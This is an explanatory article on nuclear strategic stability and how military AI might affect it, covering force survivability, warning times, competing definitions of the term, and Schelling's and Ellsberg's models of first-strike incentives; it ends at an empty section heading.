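# Strategic stability and the AI security dilemma: incentives for nuclear first use, arms racing and pre-emption

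## Nuclear forces, deterrence and the military uses of AI

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. The idea dates from the Cold War rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Analysts now apply it mostly to the United States, Russia and China, and since about 2018 many have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) is weakening it. In their account, states modernise because they fear falling behind in military AI, and each state's precautions look threatening to the others. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond and all may end up worse off. These analysts argue that the dilemma can lead to arms racing and to pressure on leaders to strike before a rival gains the advantage.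 How far they are right depends partly on AI and partly on older facts about nuclear forces, such as how many weapons would survive an attack and how many minutes a leader would have to decide.

### Deterrence by retaliation

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. None of them can reliably stop a large missile attack, so they rely on deterrence by retaliation, in which a would-be attacker expects to suffer so much in return that attacking makes no sense. For that expectation to hold, enough weapons must survive the attack, and so must somebody with the authority and the means to order their use. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb an attack on its nuclear forces and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. States have to guess how much damage an opponent's leaders would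 find unacceptable, and their guesses have differed widely.

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. First use is any use of nuclear weapons, however limited, before the opponent has used them. If a state that is losing a conventional war fires one small nuclear weapon at an airfield, that is first use but not a first strike. A first strike tempts a leader only if it would destroy most of the weapons the opponent could retaliate with, while a leader who orders a limited first use hopes the other side will back down.

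Planners also distinguish attacks by target. Counterforce means targeting the opponent's weapons and command systems rather than cities and industry. Cities are large and don't move, so a state that only wants to threaten them needs a modest number of warheads, which don't have to be very accurate. Counterforce requires many accurate warheads and current knowledge of where the opponent's weapons are. Most worries about AI and nuclear targeting concern this knowledge of weapon locations.

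In a pre-emptive attack, leaders strike first because they believe the other side is about to attack, whereas in a preventive attack they strike now because they expect the other side to be stronger later.

### Which weapons survive an attack

Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sit in silos or on mobile launchers. A silo is a fixed concrete shaft that any rival with satellites can locate. The concrete protects the missile against a near miss but not an accurate hit, so silos survive mainly because there are many of them and an attacker must use at least one warhead on each. Mobile launchers are heavy vehicles that carry missiles from their garrisons into the countryside. Dispersal makes them hard to target, but they are easy targets while parked at base.

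Bombers are very vulnerable on the ground, since a single warhead can destroy every aircraft on an airfield. But they can take off on warning and, unlike missiles, can turn back. They need hours to reach their targets and may have to get past air defences.

Submarines at sea are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States adopted them early because they believed the submarines' relative invulnerability to surprise attack would promote stability. But Kristensen and Korda add that a submarine close to an enemy coast can hit targets much faster than an ICBM can, so the same boat that secures one side's retaliation can look to the other side like the start of a first strike. Whether AI could make submarines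 and mobile launchers easier to find is contested.

The three largest arsenals differ in readiness as much as in size. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally that they keep up to date for the Federation of American Scientists, give these estimates of warheads for 2026:

| | Deployed on missiles or at bases | In reserve | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
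|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |

SIPRI's figures match these, but the same researchers compile both, so the match doesn't independently confirm them. In March 2026, the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads. The figures for China are even less certain. Kristensen and Korda base their count of 34 deployed Chinese warheads partly on US assessments and partly on what US officials told them privately.

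Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which rules out a launch within minutes and means it has to count on enough of its weapons surviving a first strike. That posture may be changing. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and China is developing an early-warning system to go with its new forces. According to Kristensen and Korda, the apparent purpose is a stronger second-strike capability.

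### Warning, command and the minutes available

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry a leader's launch orders to the weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) reports that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's early AI programmes, stresses that many ordinary military networks and sensors also feed into NC3, or could, and that nobody has a complete map of them.

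In a timeline of a Russian attack drawn up by Global Zero (2020), a disarmament group, a US infra-red satellite detects the exhaust plume about one minute after launch. An ICBM flies between Russia and the United States in less than thirty minutes. NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear risks, subtracts the time US crews need to carry out a launch order, which is two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for warning crews to decide whether the signal is real, for senior commanders to be told and lay out the options, and then for the president to choose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes for that last step. Bruce Blair, a former ICBM launch officer, gave the same figure to The Japan Times (2017) as an upper limit. Missiles from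 a nearby submarine would leave less time than these figures, which are for ICBMs launched from the other side of the world.

The ten minutes matter mostly because of launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. The alternatives are to strike pre-emptively, before any attack has begun, or to ride out the attack and retaliate with what is left. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, show that US officials saw launch on warning as a possibility by 1959. That year Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, noted that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the US time to fire its missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. The radar network of the day gave about fifteen minutes' notice.

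A further National Security Archive collection (2019) documents how firing on warning of an attack entered US war plans. A 1968 history by Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, suggested that this was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. The Carter and Reagan administrations wrote the option into the US nuclear war plan. According to the Congressional Research Service, the reasoning was that the United States could deter a Soviet attack only if it could retaliate even against a massive attack with little warning.

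Launch on warning is in effect a way to avoid losing silo-based missiles to a first strike. A commander who relies on silos may lose the missiles by waiting to see whether a warning is true, but launching on a false warning may start a nuclear war. Waiting loses little if the commander has submarines safe at sea. The United States has received false warnings of nuclear attack several times. Congress was worried enough about the short decision time to order a study of ways to lengthen it. Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out that study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

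### What militaries use AI for

Most of the military AI that affects strategic stability is in the systems that give leaders information about what is happening, and very little is involved in launching nuclear weapons.

The best-established military use of AI is in intelligence and surveillance. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to apply computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to military intelligence. Such tools are in service, and they matter for nuclear forces because the same methods might pick out a missile launcher in a satellite image.

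Decision-support software summarises information, drafts plans or proposes options to a commander. In September 2025 Shanahan said that government agencies across the United States were piloting language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and named mission analysis as one military task for them. He thought it highly likely that militaries would also adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks across several systems with little supervision.

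Proposals for early warning would use AI to sort sensor data faster and more consistently than people can, perhaps catching false alarms that a tired crew would miss. Shanahan counts better early warning among the possible stabilising effects of AI. As far as anyone outside government can tell, though, using AI to judge whether an attack is under way is still at the discussion stage.

It is harder to say how far AI has already entered NC3, because public accounts do not quite agree. Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3 or into its formal decision procedures. Yet his article also quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling senators in March 2025 that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority. The two statements are consistent only if the AI stays in systems that feed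 the nuclear ones without formally belonging to them. Kristensen and Korda, writing some months later, consider it clear that machine learning now contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems. Because these systems are so secret, they can only assume that it is used for support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routinely monitoring the forces, and that states keep it out of launch authority, targeting and crisis advice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) goes further and describes the US, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control, but it is an editorial by a group that campaigns for arms limits, and it is worded in general terms. The safest reading is that AI is used in peripheral parts of NC3 and in neighbouring conventional systems, and that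 outsiders can tell little about any use beyond that.

Cyber operations are even more obscure, because governments keep their offensive tools secret and the public record is therefore a poor guide to which ones are in service. AI can help attackers find and exploit software flaws, and help defenders find and repair them. An intrusion into NC3 could blind a state's sensors or cut its leaders off from their forces.

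Autonomous weapons that seek out a narrow class of target, such as active radars, without an operator choosing the particular one have existed for decades. A more exotic example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo designed to travel very long distances without a crew. Russia says it tested Poseidon in October 2025. The next month it launched a submarine to carry the torpedo, but the submarine had not entered service by the end of the year. Conventional autonomous weapons could also hit nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association writes that India made such an attack in its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) also records Indian strikes on Pakistani air and missile bases with likely nuclear roles, but it attributes nothing to AI, and how much autonomy the weapons had remains unclear.

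When governments discuss letting a machine make the launch decision itself, it is mainly to reject the idea. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep that decision, though the agreement is not binding.

### The setting in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, according to UN News (2026), and had provided for data exchanges and on-site inspections. (The deployed totals in the table above exceed the cap mainly because they count all the weapons stored at bomber bases.) Russia had offered to keep observing the limits for a year, but President Donald Trump did not take up the offer. Some US politicians opposed it because it might have hindered a response to China's build-up, Gulf Today (2026) reported.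 The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and commit their owners to disarmament. In May its five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time running. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the failure largely to a sentence about Iran. Negotiators had already dropped a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

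The United States is planning Golden Dome, a system of ground- and space-based missile interceptors with an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI. A defence too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an opponent had left after absorbing a first strike. Russia and China jointly declared in May that the plan threatened strategic stability. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) cites an analyst who said that China had avoided committing itself to three-way negotiations. In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that the United States was not negotiating arms control with either Russia or China.

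## What strategic stability means

Russia and China declared in May 2026 that Golden Dome threatened strategic stability, but governments have never agreed on what the term means. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) reports three senses identified by Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary at the New START talks. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up nuclear forces (arms-race stability). A broader sense is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. The broadest is a regional or global order in which states live in peace and harmony.

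What a government can call a threat to strategic stability depends on how it defines the term. A tool that found hidden missile launchers would directly affect stability in the narrow sense. In the broadest sense, a trade embargo could also undermine stability, and the term would no longer help an analyst decide what to look for in a nuclear arsenal.

James Acton, a nuclear-policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks even the narrowest of these senses is too wide. He would count an incentive to use nuclear weapons first only if it comes from fear that the other side is about to use them. He defines a relationship as stable if neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to change its force posture because the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Force posture covers the number, location and readiness of a state's weapons, and firing them is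 the most extreme change to it. Because beliefs count, a weapon that would fail can still destabilise a relationship if the opponent thinks it might work.

On this view, crisis instability and arms-race instability come from the same fear, acting over different lengths of time. A frightened government can fire within minutes, raise the alert level of its forces within hours or days, move existing weapons over months, and build new ones over years. The Chinese defence minister Lin Biao raised the alert level of his country's forces on 18 October 1969, when he feared an imminent Soviet attack. According to Acton, Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer.

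### From surprise attack to arms control

The concept of strategic stability grew out of American fear of a Soviet surprise attack. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France held a conference in Geneva on preventing one. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research corporation that worked for the US Air Force, advised the American delegation. His essay "The Delicate Balance of Terror", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, strongly influenced the economist Thomas Schelling, who usually gets the credit for the concept. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026), historians still disagree about whether Wohlstetter, Schelling or the strategist Bernard Brodie had the idea first.

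For the Geneva talks, three analysts wrote a top-secret paper, now declassified, that turned stability into a test. McRae, Lowry and Harrison (1958), in *Stability*, wanted to judge whether a system of inspections would make a surprise attack less likely. They called a situation unstable when either superpower would find it in its national interest to launch one. A rational attacker, they assumed, would want to do at least "critical" damage to the enemy's cities while keeping the damage to its own cities below that level. They set the critical level at the death of 20 per cent of the urban population, admitted that any such figure was arbitrary, and sorted the possible results of an attack into four kinds:

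| | Victim suffers less than critical damage | Victim suffers critical damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker suffers less than critical damage** | Indecision | Attack motivated |
| **Attacker suffers critical damage** | Positive deterrence | Deterrence |

McRae and colleagues made the comparison twice, once with the Soviet Union striking first and once with the United States, because each side has to consider what the other could gain. If the United States could attack without losing its own cities but the Soviet Union could not, Soviet leaders would have reason to expect an American attack. They might then strike first even if they expected more damage in return than they would otherwise tolerate. The worst case is that both sides have a motive to attack. The best case that McRae and colleagues thought likely in the early 1960s was mutual deterrence, in which either side would destroy the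 other's cities by attacking but lose its own.

McRae and colleagues found that inspection could reduce stability, because information about missile bases also helps an attacker to target them. Equal numbers of missiles would do unequal damage, since American cities were larger and less densely populated than Soviet ones, and the group concluded that parity and stability were "not synonymous but antithetical". In their calculations, accurate missiles, large warheads and unprotected bases contributed much more to instability than the number of missiles did. A sequel two weeks later extended the test to mixed forces and to the postures they expected in 1962.

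They accepted that a state's desire to attack depends on its ambitions and values, but thought these too hard to quantify, so they left politics out and modelled only what each side was able to do. Much of the later criticism of strategic stability is about that choice.

Acton credits Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the first full account of crisis stability, which explained how the fear of being struck first is itself a reason to strike. Governments adopted the vocabulary later. In 1979 Washington and Moscow affirmed that strengthening strategic stability was in both their interests, in the *Joint Statement of Principles and Basic Guidelines for Subsequent Negotiations* (published online by CVCE). McDowell, in *Stability by Any Other Name*, a chapter published by the PIR Center, a Russian research organisation, instead dates the first agreed use of the term to a joint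 statement of 1990. That statement was more specific than the one from 1979, and in the text published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), the two governments promised to seek agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and set a suitable relationship between offensive and defensive weapons.

The two governments also agreed to put fewer warheads on each missile. A silo-based missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because an attacker who uses one or two warheads on it may destroy ten. These commitments all concern a disarming attack, and the governments promised nothing about limited first use, which Warner's narrow sense of strategic stability also covers.

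### Conventional wars, build-ups and limited nuclear use

Under the narrow definition, the relationship between two nuclear-armed states can be stable even while they fight a conventional war, as long as neither has a reason to use a nuclear weapon. Some theorists argue that nuclear stability makes such wars more likely, since leaders who are confident that neither side will use nuclear weapons have less to fear from conventional war. This is the stability–instability paradox, which Gavin traces to a 1965 essay by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. A study published by the Wilson Center (2023), a research institute in Washington, describes the Cold War worry that nuclear stalemate would push the superpowers' competition into regions of peripheral interest. According to the study, the risk is returning over Ukraine and Taiwan.

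US officials recognised early that nuclear stability would not prevent smaller wars. An arms-control outline printed with the *Letter From Gates to Herter* has a heading to the effect that a stable balance of deterrence does not significantly apply to limited wars. A senior Pentagon official sent the letter to the State Department late in the Eisenhower years.

The war in Ukraine fits the paradox only in part. Russia invaded a state without nuclear weapons, and Russia and NATO have avoided open war with each other. But in *Strategic stability in the third nuclear age*, a paper for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, Kroenig (2024) recalls that many analysts saw a significant risk of Russian nuclear use after Ukraine's successful counter-offensive in late summer 2022. That risk is hard to reconcile with the idea that nuclear stalemate had made the war safe to fight. Kroenig also thinks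 that nuclear use is most likely to result from the escalation of a conventional war. If so, a relationship can be stable when a conventional war begins and become unstable as one side starts to lose.

Gavin adds that nobody has settled whether strategic stability should produce fewer crises or more. It might calm rivals who see that neither can change the situation, or it might embolden them. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Acton quotes, warned that "too much stability could make the world safe for coercion and violence", though he doubted that arms control would ever produce that much stability.

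The two halves of the narrow definition can also conflict. If a state that fears an attack on its silos builds mobile missiles, its opponent has less to gain by striking first, so crisis stability improves. But the state has also enlarged its force, and the opponent may respond by enlarging its own. The Soviet SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile aimed at Western Europe, is an example. According to the historian Susan Colbourn, whom Gavin cites, American negotiators in the arms talks of the period had named mobility and reduced vulnerability among their criteria for strategic stability. Soviet officials could therefore present the SS-20 as what the Americans had asked for. NATO governments feared that it would separate Europe's defence from America's. The SS-20s, and the Pershing II missiles that the United States deployed in response, brought on the last great superpower crisis of the Cold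 War.

Acton's definition classifies such cases by motive. If a state builds mobile missiles because it fears a first strike, the relationship was unstable before the build-up, and the new missiles may end the instability if the opponent can't find them. But outsiders have to guess at the motive. In 2013, Acton thought that concern for survivability might be an important reason for China's build-up, but that the evidence didn't allow a firm judgement. Kroenig finds that explanation implausible for the much larger build-up since then, because a state that wanted survivable forces would not invest in so many silos, which are easy targets. Kristensen and Korda, by contrast, think the silos are meant to strengthen China's second-strike capability.

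The definitions differ most clearly on limited nuclear first use by a state that is losing a conventional war. Its leaders fear defeat but may not fear a nuclear attack. Their incentive to use nuclear weapons makes the relationship unstable under Warner's narrow definition but not under Acton's, although Acton thinks policy should try to prevent such use as well.

His reason is that the two fears need different remedies. Governments can reduce the fear of nuclear attack with well-protected forces, better warning and reliable communication in a crisis. To reduce a weak state's reliance on nuclear threats, they may have to reduce the imbalance in conventional forces or stop trying to overthrow its government. Reducing one danger can also increase the other. Some US strategists want to be able to destroy a weaker enemy's whole nuclear arsenal, to deter its leader from firing even one weapon,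 and accept that the enemy might put its weapons on a hair trigger. Acton worries that if "instability" covers both dangers, people will argue about the word and miss the trade-off.

McDowell nevertheless counts any first use, arguing that limited use is now more likely than an attempt to disarm the opponent completely. Another reason to prefer the wider sense is that fear of defeat and fear of disarmament would be hard to separate in a real war. A state that is losing to precise conventional weapons may be losing missile launchers and command posts along with its tanks, and its leaders could fear both. Acton himself says that a full description of strategic stability must include conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear forces. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026), an article on AI in nuclear decisions, also uses the wider sense but attributes it to Acton, who argues for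 a narrower one.

### American, Russian and Chinese usage

In Acton's view, the United States is the most consistent user of the term and usually uses it in the narrow sense. He counts 49 uses of "stable", "stability" and "instability" in the main text of the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. The Review never defines them, but mostly uses them when discussing how to reduce incentives to strike first.

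By 2018 the emphasis had changed. McDowell finds only six mentions of strategic stability in that year's hundred-page review, and thinks its outlook matches a 2013 definition by Christopher Ford, later a State Department official in the first Trump administration. Ford defines strategic stability as a situation in which no power has a significant incentive to improve its relative position by using armed force directly against another. This is close to the second of Warner's senses, and it means that nuclear weapons should help prevent major wars in general. In line with this, the review said that the United States might consider nuclear use in response to some non-nuclear attacks, including attacks on civilians and infrastructure.

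Russian officials use the term even more loosely, as what Acton calls "diplomatic spackling paste". In its 2010 Military Doctrine, Russia listed attempts to destabilise individual states and regions, and to undermine strategic stability, among the main military dangers it faced. McDowell thinks this probably refers to the uprisings that had brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. But Russia also objected in the doctrine to missile defences, weapons in space and precise conventional weapons. Those objections fit the narrow definition too, because each of these could weaken Russia's ability to retaliate.

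In 2016 Putin and Xi signed a declaration that rejected a "purely military" understanding of strategic stability. They wanted the term to include respect for international law on the use of force and coercive measures, and non-interference in other countries' affairs. This matters in negotiations because Russian diplomats often insist that arms talks cover every factor affecting strategic stability. McDowell points out that if those factors include the political ones, the United States would have to reverse its policy on several major disputes to satisfy Russia.

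Much of the Chinese literature that Acton cites treats balance and symmetry as essential to strategic stability, and concludes that the classic theory does not directly fit two powers as unequal as China and the United States. Chinese officials still called regularly for disarmament that would promote "international strategic stability", without making clear what they meant. On the narrow definition, symmetry isn't necessary, because even a small force can provide a second-strike capability. Acton wrote before most of China's recent build-up, which has made the two arsenals less unequal.

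Translation adds another difficulty, because the usual Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Zatsepina explains that the English word centres on a threat to respond to an attack. *Strategicheskoe sderzhivanie* also includes taking the initiative to limit what an opponent can do. It goes on in peacetime as well as in war, and its means range from diplomacy and information campaigns to nuclear weapons. In its 2024 nuclear doctrine, the Russian government also stressed keeping an opponent uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. An action that Russian planners regard as restraining NATO could therefore look to NATO like preparation for an attack.

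Zatsepina expects AI to make such misreadings more likely, because software built on one side's assumptions would interpret signals that the other side sent under different assumptions. The argument is conceptual and draws on official documents, leaders' statements and other scholars' work. Zatsepina makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions.

The two governments have very similar policies on attacks that threaten their ability to retaliate. In the 2018 review, the United States kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear forces, their command systems or its warning sensors. McDowell records that in 2020 Russia published a similar condition, covering attacks on critical sites whose disruption would undermine its nuclear response. The two governments define strategic stability differently, but both fear losing the ability to retaliate,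 which is the fear at the centre of the narrow definition.

### Objections to the concept

In *The Strategic Stability Dialogue* (2021), Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, and Michaela Dodge agree that preventing nuclear war is the first priority, but they object to the theory that American strategists built on that goal during the Cold War. It held that no sensible leader would risk nuclear war if both societies remained vulnerable to retaliation. Analysts could therefore classify weapons as stabilising or destabilising by their technical features. Payne and Dodge call this mirror-imaging, because it assumed that Soviet leaders weighed risks as Americans did. A leader who uses nuclear threats to redraw borders doesn't fit that assumption. They argue that the same type of weapon can be stabilising if a state means to preserve the existing order and highly destabilising if it means to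 destroy it. They therefore want the United States to have a wider range of nuclear options, and the missile defences that the older theory condemned.

Kroenig defines strategic stability as a lack of incentive to conduct a nuclear first strike, much as Cold War strategists did. He suspects that geopolitics now affects it more than anything else. In his account, Russia and China want to revise the international order, and both are relying more on nuclear weapons. He recommends that the United States prepare to deploy more strategic warheads and build defences against limited Russian and Chinese missile attacks. He thinks both sides of the debate about new technologies, including AI, may overstate how important the technologies are. He cites a US congressional commission which concluded that these technologies would probably complement strategic nuclear forces but could not meaningfully replace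 them.

Intentions matter, but a planner in Beijing can't verify that American missile defences and extra warheads are there only to preserve the existing order. If the planner concludes that few Chinese missiles would get through after a US first strike, China has a reason to build more of them, and perhaps to fire early in a crisis, even if Washington's purposes are entirely defensive.

Acton had already answered similar objections from earlier critics. Supporters of strategic stability, he wrote, argue that once a political conflict has made nuclear use a realistic possibility, neither side should feel pressed to fire by the fear that the other is about to. They never claimed that weapons were the main cause of war. He also argued that the theory doesn't depend on both sides believing in it. The strategist David Yost had objected that Soviet leaders never accepted mutual vulnerability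 and sought superiority to limit the damage they would suffer in a nuclear war. Acton thinks this made crisis stability more important, because leaders who were prepared to pre-empt an American attack had to be convinced that Washington saw no advantage in making one.

Acton's definition is a good answer to the charge that the concept of strategic stability ignores politics. It is less helpful against Payne and Dodge's complaint about labelling weapons, because it also depends on what each side fears, so a missile's specifications alone aren't enough to apply it.

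Gavin, a historian, finds a conflict in Schelling's advice. Schelling is the man most closely associated with strategic stability, but he also recommended limited first use of nuclear weapons. In July 1961 President John F. Kennedy was facing Soviet pressure on West Berlin, a city deep inside East Germany that NATO could not hold with conventional forces. Schelling sent him a memo on how to use nuclear weapons if the crisis escalated that far. The United States, he wrote, "should plan for a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". He advised choosing targets for their effect on Soviet leaders' sense of risk and treated their military value as incidental. At about the same time, he and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, a book about how the superpowers could avoid a nuclear war that neither wanted. Paul Nitze, one of Kennedy's defence officials, later called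 limited first use "a mug's game", because the two sides would answer each other with ever larger salvos until one decided to launch a first strike.

Gavin attributes the conflict to America's commitments to its allies. The United States wanted to protect West Germany and also to keep it from acquiring nuclear weapons. To do both, it had to persuade the Germans that it would use nuclear weapons against a Soviet conventional attack. It could not credibly promise this if it fully accepted that its own cities were vulnerable. After signing the arms-control treaties of 1972, the United States spent heavily on accurate counterforce weapons. Gavin thinks a political bargain over Germany settled the Berlin question, and that theories of stability contributed nothing to it. He concludes that with AI, too, what states want to do with a new technology may matter more than which technologies they have.

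He also asks how fragile strategic stability is, which the early strategists disagreed about. Wohlstetter thought the balance was delicate. Others thought a few surviving weapons would deter anyone, so most improvements in an opponent's forces would make no difference. The dispute came up over Galosh, the Soviet missile-defence system of the 1960s. Few American experts expected it to work, yet by the logic of stability theory it was destabilising. The same disagreement affects any judgement about AI, since a modest improvement in finding missiles is alarming only if the balance is delicate.

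Acton's position is consistent with much of Gavin's history, because he treats strategic stability as one goal among several and expects it to conflict with others, including those of alliance politics. His definition doesn't specify how much stability a government should give up to protect an ally. A US president who threatens nuclear first use to defend an ally gives the opponent a reason to fear being hit first. That fear can make the relationship less stable by Acton's definition, even if the threat prevents a war.

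## The incentive to strike first and how it is measured

A leader who doesn't want a war may still start one for fear that the other side is about to. In a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into war this way. The paper, later a chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), opens with a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, or may think the man thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Either might then shoot in self-defence.

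Schelling started from the intuition of this spiral, but his model of it gave a different result. Many people nonetheless remember the paper for the spiral. Joshua Pollack, an arms-control analyst, told the American Physical Society in 2017 that the paper describes fears that compound until both sides are under great pressure to strike.

In the model, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5. Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither has a reason to attack. Schelling then gave each player a known chance of attacking anyway, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 0.2 on both sides, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 0.8, waiting is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The better choice changes at 0.5. Below that point, the players' worries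 about each other's worries add nothing to the danger, because both can see that the known chance of attack doesn't justify striking first. Above it, war is certain even if only one player's chance is that high, because the other has to attack in self-defence and the first player knows it.

Schelling got the spiral only by changing how the players decide. If the man's finger tightens on the trigger as he gets more frightened, the burglar sees this and becomes more frightened too, and the chance of a shot rises with every round. A government can behave like this even if nobody in it panics. If people with different views vote on an attack, more may be in favour as the danger grows, and the result may depend on who happens to be absent.

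Warning systems can have the same effect. Their operators can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and without spending more money, they can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will want its crews to react to weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. Its opponent sees the higher danger and does the same. Both would be safer if they agreed to demand stronger evidence, but neither could check that the other was complying, because outsiders can't see what rule a crew follows in reading its radar. Schelling thought the richer side might benefit from paying to improve its opponent's warning system.

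### How sure a leader must be

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) worked out how likely an enemy attack must seem before a rational leader prefers to strike first. Suppose a country loses nothing if peace holds, 60 if it strikes first, and 100 if it strikes second, after absorbing the enemy's attack. If its leader puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, waiting has an expected loss of 100p, while striking first has a loss of 60 whatever the enemy was planning. The leader therefore does better by striking first when p is above 0.6.

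Now suppose that more accurate missiles reduce the expected loss from striking first to 30, because fewer enemy weapons would survive to retaliate. A 30 per cent chance of enemy attack is then enough reason to strike first. If the enemy is in a similar position, each side knows that the other needs only a 30 per cent suspicion to attack, and so has more reason to suspect an attack.

Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. In general, it is how much worse striking first is than peace, divided by how much worse striking second is than peace. He suggested that Schelling's reciprocal fear matters most when the critical risk is low for both sides.

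His main example was a plan to put American intermediate-range missiles in Europe, at fixed sites without much protection. A Soviet surprise attack could easily destroy these missiles, so they would do little to punish one, although they seemed to strengthen deterrence by adding to the weapons that could hit the Soviet Union. They would be useful mostly in an American first strike. The plan would therefore make waiting more dangerous for Soviet leaders and give American leaders more to gain by striking first, which would lower the critical risk on both sides. Submarines and mobile missiles have the opposite effect, because the enemy can't destroy them by going first. If a country would lose at least as much by striking first as by striking second, the critical risk is 1, and its leader has no reason to strike first even when an attack is certain.

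The critical risk also depends on how bad the situation is without nuclear war. Ellsberg listed several things that could make that situation look worse to Soviet leaders, including losses in a limited war and uprisings at home. Suppose a country is losing a conventional war, and its leader rates the harm from continued restraint at 40 and the harm from striking first at 60. Striking first then becomes attractive once the chance of an enemy attack passes one third. The critical risk has fallen from 0.6 to 0.33 without any change in the nuclear forces.

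### Why leaders may still hold back

In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell objected that this approach focuses too narrowly on the advantage of striking first. He studied games in which that advantage exists but the players never attack. He identified four general conditions that guarantee this result and concluded that stability comes from several factors acting together.

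Ellsberg's calculation leaves out that a frightened leader can usually back down. Suppose that giving way would cost 20 and end the danger of attack. The leader with costs of 60 for striking first and 100 for striking second will then hold firm while the chance of attack is below 0.2 and give way when it is higher. Striking first is never this leader's best choice, although it is much better than striking second.

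Backing down works only if it ends the danger and there is time to do it. A leader who expects a concession to bring more demands, or his own overthrow, may rate the loss from backing down well above 60. If warning screens already show incoming missiles, it is too late to settle the crisis, and the leader has perhaps ten minutes to decide. Powell's result is therefore most reassuring about slow crises between governments that could both survive a diplomatic defeat.

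The incentive to strike first may make wars less common. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), this incentive sharply reduces the probability of conventional war, as the stability–instability paradox implies. Leaders of two states with vulnerable forces may avoid crises because a crisis between them may be very dangerous. Measures of first-strike incentives cover only the danger once a crisis has begun, so they can't show whether these incentives make nuclear war more or less likely overall.

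### The stability index

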